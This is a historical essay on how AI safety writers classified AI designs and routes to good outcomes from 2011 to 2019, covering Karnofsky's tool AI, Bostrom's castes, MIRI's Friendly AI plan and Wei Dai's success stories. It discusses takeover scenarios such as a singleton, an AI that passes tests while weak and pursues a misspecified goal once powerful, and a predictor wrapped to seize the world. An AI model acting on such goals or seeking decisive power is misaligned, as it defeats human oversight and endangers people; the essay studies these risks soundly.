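# From oracles, genies and sovereigns to AI safety success stories: how a classification changed, 2011 to 2019

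## What was being classified, and by whom

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Much of its early literature concerns machines that nobody had built, and writers who wanted to compare those machines sorted them into types. An "oracle", for instance, is an AI that only answers questions. "A project uses an oracle to gain a lead in research, then solves alignment" describes a route to a good future, which involves a team, some competitors and an order of events as well as a machine. Two people can agree about everything the oracle would do and still disagree about the route, because only one of them thinks the lead would last.

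Between 2011 and 2014, the best-known proposals classified machines. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tools" from "agents". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), divided AI systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. He called these classes "castes", according to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book. In September 2019, Wei Dai, a programmer who had argued about AI online for years, published a list of five "success stories", scenarios in which a line of AI safety research contributes to a good outcome.

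The change from classifying machines to classifying routes was not clear-cut. Wei Dai was already listing scenarios in July 2011, before either Karnofsky or Bostrom had published his scheme. *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, asked for a survey of the paths by which civilisation might survive, and described Wei Dai's 2019 post as "mostly about the form that the AI will end up taking".

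### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* gives a similar definition, taken from Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in which AGI systems match or exceed human performance in virtually all the domains anyone cares about. IBM's Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, doesn't meet this definition because it was good at only one narrow task.

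Writers used "AGI" for different levels of intelligence. When Karnofsky summarised the case for worrying about AGI, he meant a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way". That is closer to what Bostrom calls a superintelligence. According to Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Bostrom defines this as a mind that far outdoes the cleverest people in almost every field. Readers of these texts have to check whether a writer means a superintelligence or something less capable.

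Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. The classic argument for a fast takeoff comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that beat people at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Karnofsky doubted such a jump would happen. He thought it possible that specialised programs would change the world beyond recognition before AGI arrived.

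Takeoff speed matters because it affects how much advantage a project gets from a capability lead, the distance by which its AI is ahead of its competitors'. If AI improves gradually, a six-month lead is an ordinary commercial advantage. But if AI goes from human-level to far superhuman in three weeks, a project with that lead finishes before anyone else begins, and its AI (or whoever controls it) could become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top level of world order with no effective rival. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on the subject, took something like this as his default scenario. In a passage that Burden quotes, he expected the first self-modifying AI of superhuman ability to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Takeoff speed, the size of the lead and the existence of rivals are facts about the world around the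 machine, so classifying an AI as an "oracle" or "genie" doesn't settle them.

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions for the sake of their results. Theorists usually model it with a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number. Given some data D, the agent considers each action *a* open to it and works out a total:

Σ Pr(*o* | *a*, D) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

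For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the highest total. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth −100 scores 9 − 10 = −1, so the agent would choose to do nothing instead if doing nothing scores 0. The worry about powerful agents starts with the fact that anything people care about has no weight in the sum if U leaves it out.

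Karnofsky pointed out that an observer can fit a utility function to any set of actions after the fact, so having one in this loose sense means little. He wanted to know whether the system actually chooses its actions to maximise some quantity. Many of his opponents assumed that any AGI would. Burden is also sceptical of this assumption, because people are generally intelligent and do not obviously maximise anything.

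The Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to found, used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent agent whose goals are good for humanity. An AI could be "Unfriendly" without being malicious. The Institute argued that the things people value are a tiny subset of the things an agent might pursue, so an AI would almost certainly be Unfriendly if its designers had taken no special care over its goals.

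"Alignment" is a later and broader term than "Friendliness". Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would therefore be aligned with him, but not Friendly. According to Longterm Wiki's history of the Institute, the word "alignment" was coined more than a decade after the Institute took up the problem, so a search for it in the texts of 2011 will miss most of the discussion, which uses "Friendliness" instead.

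### The people and where they argued

The Singularity Institute is the oldest of the organisations. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its early purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. It later stopped trying to build such a system and studied the dangers instead. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015 (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 (Burden has 2012, but the announcement is dated 30 January 2013). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, and that the two bodies had agreed on a new name to avoid confusion. The Institute had also handed its rationality training to another group and planned to do only research from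 then on.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its future. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch lists physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic in Bostrom's background, as well as philosophy.

Karnofsky came to the subject from outside, because people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute as a charity. He concluded that a donation would do no good, and that the Institute's plan, if it affected the risk of human extinction at all, would raise it. His post advised people not to fund the Institute. Muehlhauser, who worked there, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

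Most of this happened on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI. Karnofsky posted his critique only there because he thought everyone likely to be interested would see it. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for more technical work on AI safety, followed in 2018, and Wei Dai's 2019 post appeared on both sites.

Wei Dai came from cryptography. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists Dai's software library Crypto++, his 1998 proposal for a digital currency called b-money (which the bitcoin white paper cites) and, from April 2009, many LessWrong posts on decision theory, ethics and AI strategy. He criticized the Institute's plans and was also one of the people who took them most seriously.

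Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah come into this history later. Christiano was at UC Berkeley in November 2012, when he and Yudkowsky were two of the four participants in a week-long workshop on logic and probability (MIRI, 2013). He later developed the idea of a corrigible AI, one that lets its operators correct it and helps them do so. Shah was a safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular digest of new work. He proposed AI systems that follow human norms.

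### The order of events

Most of the dates below come from Rice and *Timeline of AI safety*. GiveWell (2011) published the first entry, a conversation between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a major early funder of AI safety work. The May 2012 post is *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn discuss the Singularity Institute, including the idea of AI as a tool |
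| 6 July 2011 | Wei Dai posts an outline of possible scenarios "that are not completely disastrous" |
| 13 July 2011 | Wei Dai posts "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" |
| 11 May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his critique, with the distinction between tools and agents |
| By September 2012 | Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky reply |
| 30 January 2013 | The Singularity Institute announces its new name |
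| 17 July 2013 | Wei Dai posts "Three Approaches to 'Friendliness'" |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens |
| 6 September 2019 | Wei Dai posts "AI Safety 'Success Stories'" |

Karnofsky proposed tool AI, and explained it at length, two years before Bostrom's book came out. The book is far better known and its chapter puts tools last among the castes, so someone who starts there may think tool AI was a minor addition to Bostrom's scheme. Oracles are older than both men's schemes. Yudkowsky had already argued against them in "Dreams of Friendliness", which Karnofsky quotes but finds too vague to count as a reply to his own idea.

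### How to tell that one text fed another

Dates can rule a borrowing out. To establish one takes more.

A citation is good evidence that a writer had read the earlier text, but weaker evidence that it influenced him. Karnofsky cites a 2012 paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom to complain that it treats an oracle as an agent shut in a box. He also quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that somebody would prove an AI design safe and then find an error in the proof or in the formal definition of safety behind it. Wei Dai said that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of practice. So he had a part in the argument over tool AI seven years before he published his own list. It may have been a small part, since Karnofsky uses the comment to illustrate his own view and adds that it understates the risks.

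A shared term can be better evidence of borrowing if it is unusual. Bostrom's chapter has a section headed "Tool-AIs", and it is hard to believe that he came to that phrase without Karnofsky. "Oracle" is much weaker evidence, because people can arrive at the idea independently. Yudkowsky, in a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, wrote about what happens "when someone reinvents the Oracle AI". "Singleton" is also weak evidence of the book's influence. It appears in Wei Dai's 2019 list, but according to Rice he had used it in a post title in January 2010, so he cannot have learned it from a book published in 2014.

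An author's own statement is the best evidence of where an idea came from, though authors forget. Wei Dai credited Shah with one of his five stories and, in the discussion under the post, with being the first to use the phrase "success story" in this sense. But he also said he could not find where Shah had described the scenario, and asked whether someone else had.

Resemblances are common, but they are the weakest evidence of influence. In her 2014 notes, Grace suggested comparing Bostrom's castes by oversight, the degree to which people have an ongoing say in what the AI does. Wei Dai's 2019 post compares his stories in a table on seven points, including autonomy, which he explains as the opposite of having a human in the loop. That is nearly the same scale reversed. He may have got the idea from her, but anyone who compared a machine that waits for orders with one that doesn't would soon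 notice the difference. Since these writers all read the same website, both could also have picked it up from a third person's post.

A missing citation does not prove much either. Muehlhauser saw Karnofsky's critique before it was published, and drafts of other pieces presumably circulated too. In January 2019 Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why so much discussion was happening in private Google Docs, where later readers cannot follow it.

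## The Singularity Institute's plan and its rivals, 2011 to 2013

In 2011 the Singularity Institute meant to build the first superintelligence itself. In a video that went online that year, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to make a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He said somebody had to do it, and "'Someone' is us". A commenter quoted the passage in December 2025 under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), during an argument about what the Institute had been planning.

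The plan was roughly for a small team to solve the theory of Friendly AI, which meant learning how to give a machine good goals and how to keep those goals fixed while the machine rewrote its own code. The team would then build such a machine before anyone else built a superintelligence of any kind. The machine would improve itself until nobody could compete with it, and from then on it would shape the future. In 2011 Wei Dai and others just called this sort of AI a Friendly AI. They later called it a "sovereign", because it acts in the world on its own in pursuit of broad aims.

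Yudkowsky's best-known proposal was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that. The team didn't expect to write out a list of good things for the AI to pursue. By 2013 Yudkowsky had set CEV aside as too difficult for the moment. He still expected the rule for working out human values to be only a tenth of the job, with the rest spent building the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

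### Why the Institute wanted to build its own

The reasoning behind the plan is easiest to follow in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In October 2013 Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Karnofsky opened by admitting that he and the two researchers often told each other MIRI's strategy was bad, although he didn't really know what it was.

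Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". Karnofsky wondered whether MIRI should instead publish safety results for other people to use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of finding an AGI project 30 years later that was about to destroy the world, and giving its staff results that would make their AI safe. He thought they would need to have designed it for safety from the start.

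His argument depends on a difference between beliefs and values. Suppose an AI is pursuing smiles, though its programmers think it is pursuing happiness. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests in a row. Once it is powerful, it can cover everything in smiley faces. The AI would know the difference between a smiley face and a happy person. A false belief would make its predictions fail, so it could correct the belief ("reality bites back", as Yudkowsky put it), but having the wrong goal would not make its predictions fail.

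Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that an AI with so crude a goal would get far enough to be dangerous. Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might have a badly mistaken picture of the world, and so fail before becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but thought an AI could work without being safe. Steinhardt also thought that "from the ground up" was one end of a sliding scale, and that the more safety research people had done, the later they could add the results to somebody else's AI. If he was right, MIRI could help whichever project was ahead, and had much less reason to build an AI itself.

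Yudkowsky also expected AI to "go Foom", slang for taking off very fast. He said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation if he foresaw a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. A fast takeoff would come without that warning. It would also explain how a small nonprofit could beat richer competitors, since a short lead would be enough.

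The plan also depended on the competitors being careless. Steinhardt suggested that companies had good commercial reasons to learn how to give machines the right goals. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, and Steinhardt didn't know of anybody. "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years," Yudkowsky said. Steinhardt then brought up programs that infer an expert driver's goals by watching them drive. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers had already told those programs what kinds of road there were, and he doubted that commercial work would lead smoothly from there to human values.

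Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is nothing like a system designed for safety. He apparently didn't mean to raise a difficulty, but this implied that the careful team would have to take a harder route than its competitors and still build AGI first.

### Wei Dai's case for improving people first

Wei Dai thought the team would probably fail and might build an Unfriendly AI in the attempt. He had argued against the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of AI and studying how to raise human intelligence. He made the case at more length in his July 2011 post on strategies for the Singularity, meaning the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the upheaval that would follow.

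Like the Institute, he assumed that humanity would eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because otherwise an Unfriendly one would probably appear or civilisation would collapse. But he disagreed about what should come first. People could try to write the AI from scratch straight away, or improve human minds first and leave the AI to people with improved minds.

The choice depended heavily on two unknowns, the difficulty of the task and the chance of building an Unfriendly AI by accident. If the task takes ten people with IQs of 200, there is little point in starting now. Wei Dai supposed that the risk of an accident rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. Presumably the least able builders can't make a superintelligence at all, while the most able can make a Friendly one or can tell when to stop. He suspected that humanity was in between, where the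 risk is highest.

Wei Dai reasoned that humans seem "at best just barely smart enough" to build an Unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if the same intelligence were enough for a Friendly one, which is surely no easier. A commenter objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, since humans invented both windmills and space shuttles. Wei Dai answered that he was thinking of the next hundred years at most, because enhancement or uploading would probably arrive within that time even if nobody pushed for it. The argument is more plausible with that limit, but it still rests on his intuition about how hard the two problems are, and he acknowledged that it was difficult to do much better than gut instinct.

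Wei Dai's preferred alternative was to produce more geniuses. Cloning or embryo selection might give the world many people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and everyone else would try to delay serious AI work until these people had grown up and become researchers. Drugs or neurosurgery might help living people. He also considered whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software (an "upload") and can then enhance the copy. One commenter wanted an organisation to plan for being the first to run a team of uploaded Friendly AI researchers at high speed. Wei Dai thought that if a project of this kind went wrong, human values would be more likely to keep some influence over the future.

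Another commenter expected economic and political pressure to produce an Unfriendly AI within a few decades, probably too soon for smarter humans to help. Wei Dai replied that a Friendly AI would probably come too late as well. If AGI turns out to be very hard, the Institute's task of building a Friendly AI will be at least as hard, but embryo selection will be no harder than before, so the people working on it would gain time.

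He also thought that trying to build Friendly AI had drawbacks. It would give competitive people another reason to build AGI, the team's ideas and code would leak unless its security was nearly perfect, and it would be hard to campaign against AI while building one.

Wei Dai, commenting under his own post, quoted Yudkowsky's answer on enhancement from a paper Yudkowsky had published in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that if AI is far harder than enhancement, enhanced people will arrive first and the work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. But waiting could be fatal if AI is easier, as building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the same size. He wasn't certain of this, and wrote that he "may switch jobs" if someone found a way of augmenting people that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter.

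Wei Dai replied that working on Friendly AI could do harm. If Unfriendly AI and enhancement are about equally hard, and Friendly AI is much harder, then effort spent on Friendly AI takes people and money away from enhancement and makes Unfriendly AI more likely to come first. This is a good reply, because very few people were working on any of these things. Justin Shovelain had also argued for enhancement first in a draft he circulated, and he told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people he had shown it to agreed or nearly agreed.

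### A question that starts from the outcome

Wei Dai opened the 2011 post by asking "In what direction should we nudge the future" to get the best chance of a positive Singularity. He had considered other wordings. He thought Yudkowsky instinctively asked what quest to embark on to save the world, but Wei Dai worried that thinking about quests encourages people to show off rather than plan.

In March 2012, Muehlhauser borrowed the question, with credit, to open *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the introduction to a series on strategy. He changed "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion". Anyone who asks this question has already chosen the outcome and is looking for a way to reach it, which might be a Friendly AI, a delay or a programme of embryo selection. Muehlhauser listed 25 examples of what he wanted to find out, including how to reduce the risk of an arms race and how hard it would be to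 stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly. Only one, on whether oracles are feasible, names a type from Bostrom's later list.

Both men had a single good outcome in mind and asked only how to reach it, so this was not yet a classification of outcomes. At least one commenter rejected even that outcome and preferred a machine that would leave the universe lifeless. The commenter feared that an almost Friendly AI could create a living hell for the rest of time.

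Another exchange in the comments is closer to the 2019 post. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, almost certainly Stuart Armstrong, had recommended whole brain emulation and "a solid push" to see whether oracles could work. Wei Dai asked him what path he saw "from a successful Oracle AI to a positive Singularity". (Another commenter's reference to "Wei's point" that oracles don't help much identifies Wei Dai as the questioner.) Wei Dai suggested a possible answer himself, which was to use an oracle to develop brain emulation and then have the emulated researchers create a Friendly AI. Seven years before his list of success stories, he was granting that one type of system might work and asking how it would lead to a good future.

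Armstrong suggested that an oracle might help people build a Friendly AI or frighten them into taking the problem seriously. Wei Dai thought it would be much easier to get from an oracle to an Unfriendly AI than to a Friendly one, because somebody would still have to solve ethics. Armstrong explained that he wanted people to build oracles only if they were already building something worse. He wanted to make sure that the first AGIs would be oracles, whoever made them.

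Wei Dai asked why oracles would matter if Unfriendly AIs followed immediately after them. Armstrong answered that oracles would give people a period in which they knew superintelligence was possible and were still alive to do something about it, and that they could use the time for experiments. He thought this would help most in a medium-speed takeoff, because a fast one would leave no time and in a slow one people would move beyond oracles before AI became dangerous. Wei Dai asked how long the period would last, and Armstrong gave no figure. The discussion stalled on questions about time and competitors, which the word "oracle" leaves open.

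Armstrong also reported that his colleagues were less sure of a fast takeoff than the Institute was. They gave a probability of between 20% and 80% to each of the three steps in the argument: that AI is possible this century, that it would take off fast, and that this would mean doom. He remembered the product as 10 to 20%. If each step has a 55% probability, for example, the product is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. At these odds AI is still one of the largest risks, but there is much less reason to stake everything on winning one race.

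### Why the strategy work stalled

Muehlhauser published further instalments until 7 April 2012. The last was an analysis in the form of a probability tree. Later that year Wei Dai asked why the Institute and LessWrong had produced no good strategists, and Muehlhauser agreed that the work was "bogged down".

Some of Muehlhauser's reasons were practical. Anna Salamon had left strategy work to launch the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the Institute's rationality training, and Carl Shulman was on unpaid leave. Muehlhauser couldn't easily continue his series because nobody had written up the basic material that each new argument relied on. Much of what the staff knew existed only as notes and half-finished models.

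Recruitment was also a problem. A few mathematicians came when the Institute asked for them, and they could soon show whether they were useful. But when it asked for strategists, Muehlhauser wrote, he was "inundated" with people who had thought about the subject for a month and read fewer than 100 pages. He thought the Institute could judge a strategist properly only after waiting for the candidate to read 500 pages and then spending months talking with them.

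Wei Dai thought the problem was more basic, because people had only intuition for weighing strategic considerations against each other. His example was a small team working in secret under time pressure. He thought there must be a limit to how confident such a team could reasonably be that its design was correct, and that this limit mattered enormously, but he had no idea how to derive it other than to "make it up". Muehlhauser had similar doubts about filling a probability tree with invented numbers. He hoped to recommend policies that looked promising and would also provide information, such as how hard Friendly AI is, but he said, "Right now I expect to fail."

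At the start of 2013 he moved his attention from strategy to technical research. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he told Karnofsky's group that only people trying to build a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions, such as how many of the designs close to one would be worse than a machine that turned everything into paperclips. Technical work also attracted cleverer people and more interest from universities, and other groups, including Bostrom's institute, had taken over the strategy. Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on the nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence* so that some of the mathematicians would think about strategy as well. These reasons are sensible, but the shift meant that MIRI was doing less to find out whether its plan was good just as it committed more of its staff to that plan.

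### Wei Dai reopens the argument

In December 2025 Wei Dai argued that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, and that people could have known this at the time. His claim was stronger than the usual objection that alignment looked too hard, which had already led MIRI to give up on the plan.

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* gave five arguments against MIRI's plan. MIRI was relying on its own controversial philosophy of ethics. A small team couldn't expect to find every hidden safety problem, so the plan was pointless if the team was too cautious ever to launch its AI, and reckless if it launched anyway. Success would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world. Most of the world wouldn't have trusted them with that power. The plan also encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

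Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with what he called 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He thought Wei Dai had confused the plan to build a Friendly AI with Yudkowsky's public warnings. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced him to an investor, but neither event had much to do with MIRI building anything. Byrnes guessed that Demis Hassabis, another founder, had expected MIRI to fail. On this evidence, the fifth argument is the weakest on Wei Dai's list. Byrnes thought the problems raised in the other arguments would apply to any project to build superintelligence, including a large international one. He had understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, and listing the plan's faults doesn't rebut that case.

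Another commenter said that if MIRI had found a real solution and "triple quadruple checked everything", he would probably have wanted it to go ahead. Wei Dai answered with the warning from cryptography that Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, and added that the faulty proofs in that field had been open to a research community with every reason to look for mistakes. He would have been more comfortable if thousands of researchers had examined a design for years or decades, but MIRI needed speed and secrecy.

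Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that MIRI had ever planned to take over the world, and Wei Dai removed that phrase from the post. In the decade that Habryka had known its staff, MIRI had mostly tried to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. But that decade began after the period in question, and the 2011 video is explicit. MIRI had softened its position by 2013. Under that year's bylaws, a compromise between Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, MIRI would build a superintelligence only "as necessary", and Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement". Habryka also recalled Shulman's prediction that a small team would be able to stop if it couldn't show that its design was safe, and he thought MIRI had done so after several years of confidential research. If so, Wei Dai was right that the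 launch would never happen, but the team was less reckless than he had feared.

Byrnes and Habryka disagreed about human intelligence enhancement. Byrnes pointed out that existing geniuses have mostly not worked on Friendly AI and have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI. On the simplest model, having more geniuses would just bring unfriendly AI sooner. Habryka had reread the old threads and now thought enhancement looked much more promising than building Friendly AI directly. Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI had put people off enhancement after 2011, though he had no direct evidence. One commenter suggested another reason. When he told people that somebody ought to fund enhancement, they sometimes replied that they thought MIRI was already working on it.

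## Karnofsky's tool AI and the replies to it

Wei Dai wanted people to become smarter before anyone built a Friendly AI, while Karnofsky thought the Institute was planning to build the wrong kind of machine. In his critique of May 2012, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute had a finished design and a proof of Friendliness it believed airtight, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. Even then, he put the chance of a result as bad as an Unfriendly AI at more than 90%. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that the Institute meant to switch on an all-powerful agent without experimenting first.

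### An AI that works like Google Maps

Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that worked like Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program doesn't score routes by whether the driver will follow them, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick people.

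Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the likely effects of A and other actions that would score well. The agent carries out A. Karnofsky thought it was a "category error" to describe the tool as wanting anything, because neither of its instructions is to bring about a high value of P. He thought the tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he didn't expect it to deceive the user deliberately.

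Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software could run as a tool. Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with their scores. So he asked what sort of AGI would let its designers write in a utility function by hand but not let them replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain. This was a good question to put to the Institute, whose plan needed designers to have precise control over what the AI did. Copying and augmenting a human brain without understanding it would rule out both a tool and Friendliness theory.

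Karnofsky argued that a tool was not an oracle. In one account of oracles he had read, people shut an Unfriendly AI in a box and force it to answer questions. In another, they give the AI a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, which might be as hard to get right as Friendliness. He thought a tool would not need to be confined or given such a goal.

Karnofsky had not always distinguished tools from oracles. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the record of a phone call and emails between the two men, he introduced the idea of a tool AI as what some people called "Oracle AI", and two weeks later he still described it as a form of oracle. The two differ in how the program arrives at its answers, and a user who typed in questions and read the answers might never notice the difference. A classification by behaviour towards users would therefore put tools and oracles together.

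### The program he wrote for Tallinn

On the phone in May 2011, Tallinn objected that the calculation itself had to be safe. An oracle might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to find an answer or to check it. Karnofsky replied by email that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight, once somebody knew how to program it, and had done so without rewriting their own code. Prediction could go the same way. On 18 May he wrote out a sketch of the program he had in mind:

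1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` takes the user's request and turns it into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand what people want about as well as a person does.
2. `foreach` starts a loop through a fixed list, `all_possible_actions`.
3. `prediction_function` works out what would happen if somebody took the action. It uses a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process, and applies the human method of prediction on much better hardware.
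4. `utility_function` gives the predicted outcome a score.
5. `if` compares this score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the program stores the action as the leading one.
6. `report` displays the leading action after the loop has finished. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions.

If a driver asks for the fastest way to the airport and the program predicts times of 40, 35 and 50 minutes for three routes, it stores the first route, replaces it with the second, rejects the third and displays the second. The route has no effect until the driver sets off.

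Karnofsky said that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn named the prediction function. He thought the sketch hid every potential problem there, since a function that could predict the whole world as well as an AGI would already be most of an AGI. Bostrom later raised a related worry in *Superintelligence*, that a powerful enough search inside a tool could find dangerous plans.

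Tallinn also thought the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could attach a simple "master program" that repeatedly queried the predictor for the next action and then carried it out. In his example, the program queried the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. In Karnofsky's sketch, adding such a program means replacing the last line with one that executes the leading action. Karnofsky granted that it would probably work.

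He was more worried about the user. He called the system "enormously dangerous", because it would help its owner get whatever they wanted, including superweapons. "The first reckless and unethical person to turn theirs on probably wins," he wrote, and he thought a lead of one day might be decisive. So even in 2011 he thought that whether a tool led to a good future depended on who had it and how far ahead they were.

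The emails also help to date Bostrom's scheme. On 25 May 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky about a "useful classification" from Bostrom's forthcoming book: oracles, genies and sovereigns. Karnofsky therefore knew of these types a year before he published his critique. Tallinn's list did not include tools, which fits the view that Bostrom added them in response to Karnofsky.

By the end of June, Tallinn and Karnofsky had found where they disagreed. Tallinn thought Karnofsky could dismiss the Institute's work only if the first AGI was of the Google Maps kind, had no side effects, and was never used to build an AGI of another kind. He gave this combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people working with narrow AI would make the Institute's research obsolete before any AGI existed. For instance,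 a specialised "philosopher AI" might quickly redo everything the Institute had done.

### From a tool to a Friendly AI

By 2012 Karnofsky had heard several objections so often that he answered them in advance. One was from people who expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and who thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He thought developers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop it, which would leave them with a better tool. He also thought any software able to improve itself in the relevant way could already serve as a powerful tool.

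Others pointed out that a program may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool takes its data as fixed, but can recommend what more to collect and how if that would help. After the tool had proved reliable, people could drop some of the checks on these recommendations, one field at a time. This is a sensible way to run a project, but it might also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

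A third group thought that somebody would build an agent anyway to beat competitors. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down to use Friendliness theory, and that security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He didn't say who would enforce them. His reply weakens the case for the Institute's research more than it strengthens the case for tools, because a careful project with a tool could still lose to a careless one with an agent.

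Karnofsky's most ambitious claim was that a tool-AGI could help people work out how to build a Friendly AI, and might be useful enough to make all earlier work on Friendliness irrelevant. People could inspect its reasoning and predictions, and test a utility function before putting it into an agent. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI would pass ordinary tests, but a tool that predicted well could show users the smiley faces that would result, and they could then change the utility function and ask again.

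Karnofsky's proposal describes a route to a good outcome as well as a type of machine. People would build the tool, use it to study agents, and then build a safe agent if they still wanted one. This answers the question Wei Dai had put to Armstrong about how a successful oracle would lead to a positive Singularity. Wei Dai's 2019 list includes a similar story, which he called Research Assistant. Karnofsky doesn't say how long the project would need to stay ahead while it did the research, although he had told Tallinn that even a day could matter.

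### Yudkowsky's four points

Yudkowsky (2012) answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He preferred to call Karnofsky's system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

Yudkowsky first denied that a tool would make the Institute's work useless. He argued that whoever built one would still have to give it an accurate model of the world and some way of finding the user in that model. He would want mostly the same team for the job, with a little less emphasis on the mathematics of self-modification. Karnofsky's argument seemed to him like assuming that an expert who had increased an orange company's sales couldn't do the same for a banana company.

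Yudkowsky next argued that tools have hidden dangers of their own. A programmer has to turn "Show people plans, and don't do anything" into mathematics, which is harder than saying it in English. He went through the program from the Tallinn emails and called four parts of it "magical", meaning only that nobody had explained how they worked. They were the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the method of choosing a plan and the explanation.

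Choosing a plan is difficult because no computer can check every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. Yudkowsky compared the problem to Rubik's Cube, where a computer can check any proposed solution exactly but still can't find the shortest solution to every position. It took decades of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves any cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on the best human work would have to do original research and write its own code. It would also return a good plan rather than the best one, and its choice would depend on the details of the search as well as on the user's wishes.

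Explaining the recommendation is just as hard. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. After having to take a dozen answers on faith, users will want to require that the plan be understandable.

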